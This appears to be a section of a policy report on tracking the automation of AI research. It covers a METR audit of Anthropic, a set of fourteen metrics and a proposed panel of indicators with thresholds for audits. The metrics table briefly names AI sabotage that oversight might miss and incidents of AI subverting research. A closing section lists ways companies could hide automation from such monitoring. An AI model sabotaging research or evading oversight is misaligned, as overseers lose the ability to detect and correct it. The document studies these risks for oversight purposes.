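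In the formula for research pace used earlier, a small difference in assumptions can separate these answers. With equal weights on human work and computing power, a fivefold productivity gain doubles the pace if σ (the ease of substitution) is about 0.74, but doubling it takes a 40-fold gain if σ is about 0.51. A company and its critics could therefore agree on every productivity figure and still disagree about whether the company had crossed a threshold.

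### What an audit adds

An auditor can see data that outsiders can't. METR reviewed Anthropic's results for released and unreleased models, along with its computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

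The central estimate of a twofold pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to research that is harder to judge.

Outsiders can't check much of the work, either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which redactions mattered. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR accepts no payment for such work but receives access to AI models from the companies it evaluates.

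### Fourteen measures of automation

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research and people's ability to oversee it. Outsiders could estimate headcount and computer use, and could also work on several of the other metrics.

| Type | Metrics | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; computing power needed for a fixed result | Run most of these on released models, though testing a company's oversight requires access to its systems |
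| Surveys | Staff views on AI's help; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Design the questions, but companies must ask them |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; incidents in which AI subverts research | Very little, except study defects in open projects |
| Organisation | Researcher headcount and performance; distribution of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval | Estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, and computing use roughly from spending |

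Chan and colleagues consider performance on research tasks a leading indicator, but many of the other metrics only measure automation that has already happened. Headcount could even mislead people about whether automation is increasing. Headcount should fall if AI replaces researchers, but until AI can do everything, it may make each researcher more valuable and lead companies to hire more.

How a company divides its computing power between its own agents and its customers may be more useful. If the agents' share grows, that suggests more automation and not just a growing business. Outsiders can estimate total spending but not this split, so the company would have to report it.

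The most dangerous change could also look small. Suppose AI does 95% of research work instantly and people do the remaining 5%. By Amdahl's law, the work goes 20 times as fast as it would without AI. If AI's share rises by four percentage points to 99%, the work goes 100 times as fast. Computing power would probably limit the gain well before that, but a panel should still track each of the last tasks that people do instead of relying on an average.

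### A panel of public traces, company reports and audits

Combining these sources makes up for some of their weaknesses. Public traces are frequent and hard for one company to control, company reports cover private work, and audits can check the reports. Here is one way to set up such a panel:

| Source and frequency | Measure | Raises concern | Lowers concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public projects, monthly | Releases from a fixed group of AI projects, and who approved them | Releases rise by a third or more and agents do most of the approving | Only commits and pull requests rise |
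| Public contests, quarterly | Human hours and computing cost for each 1% improvement | Both keep falling | Hours stay flat, or computing costs rise sharply |
| Public tests, at each major model release | Agents' answers to open-ended research questions | Experts who don't know the author accept them | Experts find basic flaws |
| Company reports, monthly | How often people step in on long tasks, and how much research planning AI leads | People rarely step in and AI leads the planning | People still step in often and set the direction |
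| Company reports, quarterly | Computing power for internal agents and for customers | The internal share rises quickly | The two grow together |
| Audits, twice a year and after an alarm | Progress of unreleased models, allowing for computing power | Progress keeps accelerating and AI is the main cause | Computing power explains the change, or the pace slows |

People should worry most if several indicators with different sources of error show that the same research result takes less human effort. Rising code output should worry them much less if contests still take as many human hours per improvement and people still make the main research decisions. Steady public indicators aren't reassuring by themselves, because a company could automate its research without changing any of them.

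Epoch AI's list of research tasks would help keep definitions consistent across the company rows. Anthropic and OpenAI already use Epoch AI's work in their reports. Anthropic uses it to describe how far AI automates each kind of task, and OpenAI uses it to describe the kinds of task its agents do.

The response should become stronger as the evidence does. If only the public measures raise concern, analysts could spend two weeks checking whether new defaults, changed definitions or a few very busy projects explain the change. If they don't, and results from a contest or research test also support it, companies could answer a fixed list of questions within a month. Worrying answers would lead to an audit. If the audit also raised concern, limits already set by the company or a government would take effect.

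These steps may be too slow. Two weeks of checking, a month for answers and another 11-week audit add up to four months, plus the time a change takes to show in the public data. A regular audit already under way would save most of those four months. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several leading indicators in real time.

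By these standards, the evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. METR's findings on Anthropic's pace and the rapid growth in how long OpenAI's agents run both raise concern. But OpenAI's agents still do little high-level planning, and experts rejected the papers that agents wrote in Kirgis and colleagues' test. Overall, the evidence fits a large speedup under human direction better than it fits research that runs without people.

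### When a trace becomes a trigger

Once a measure can trigger an audit or a limit, people have a reason to distort it. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. Companies might also publish strong results for marketing and leave out weak ones, so the bias could run in either direction.

Many public traces are easy to manipulate without making the research any less automated. A company can turn off its agents' signatures, move projects to private repositories or have a person click "approve" on every change. Moving staff to a contractor lowers headcount, and a broader definition of "supervises" can make a task that AI does almost alone look like one that a person leads.

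Limits can also shift work without anyone trying to evade them. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for the Astra training work that OpenAI tracks fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. A panel that tracked only Astra would have shown a sharp slowdown, although total computing use had hardly changed.

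Rules that cover all of a company's research computing would prevent that mistake. Combining measures that are hard to fake all at once also helps. A company that reports few internal agents should have computing bills and staff hours to match, and an auditor can compare these with a random sample of agents' logs. Large research runs also use so much computing power that they are hard to keep out of a company's own accounts.

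A single cut-off also tempts companies to report a figure just below it. If the limit is a twofold speedup, 1.97 counts as safe and 2.03 doesn't, though no current method can tell the two apart. One remedy is to increase scrutiny gradually, starting well below two, and to make companies publish their estimate with its range. An estimate of 1.97 with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 would then lead to almost the same checks as 2.03.
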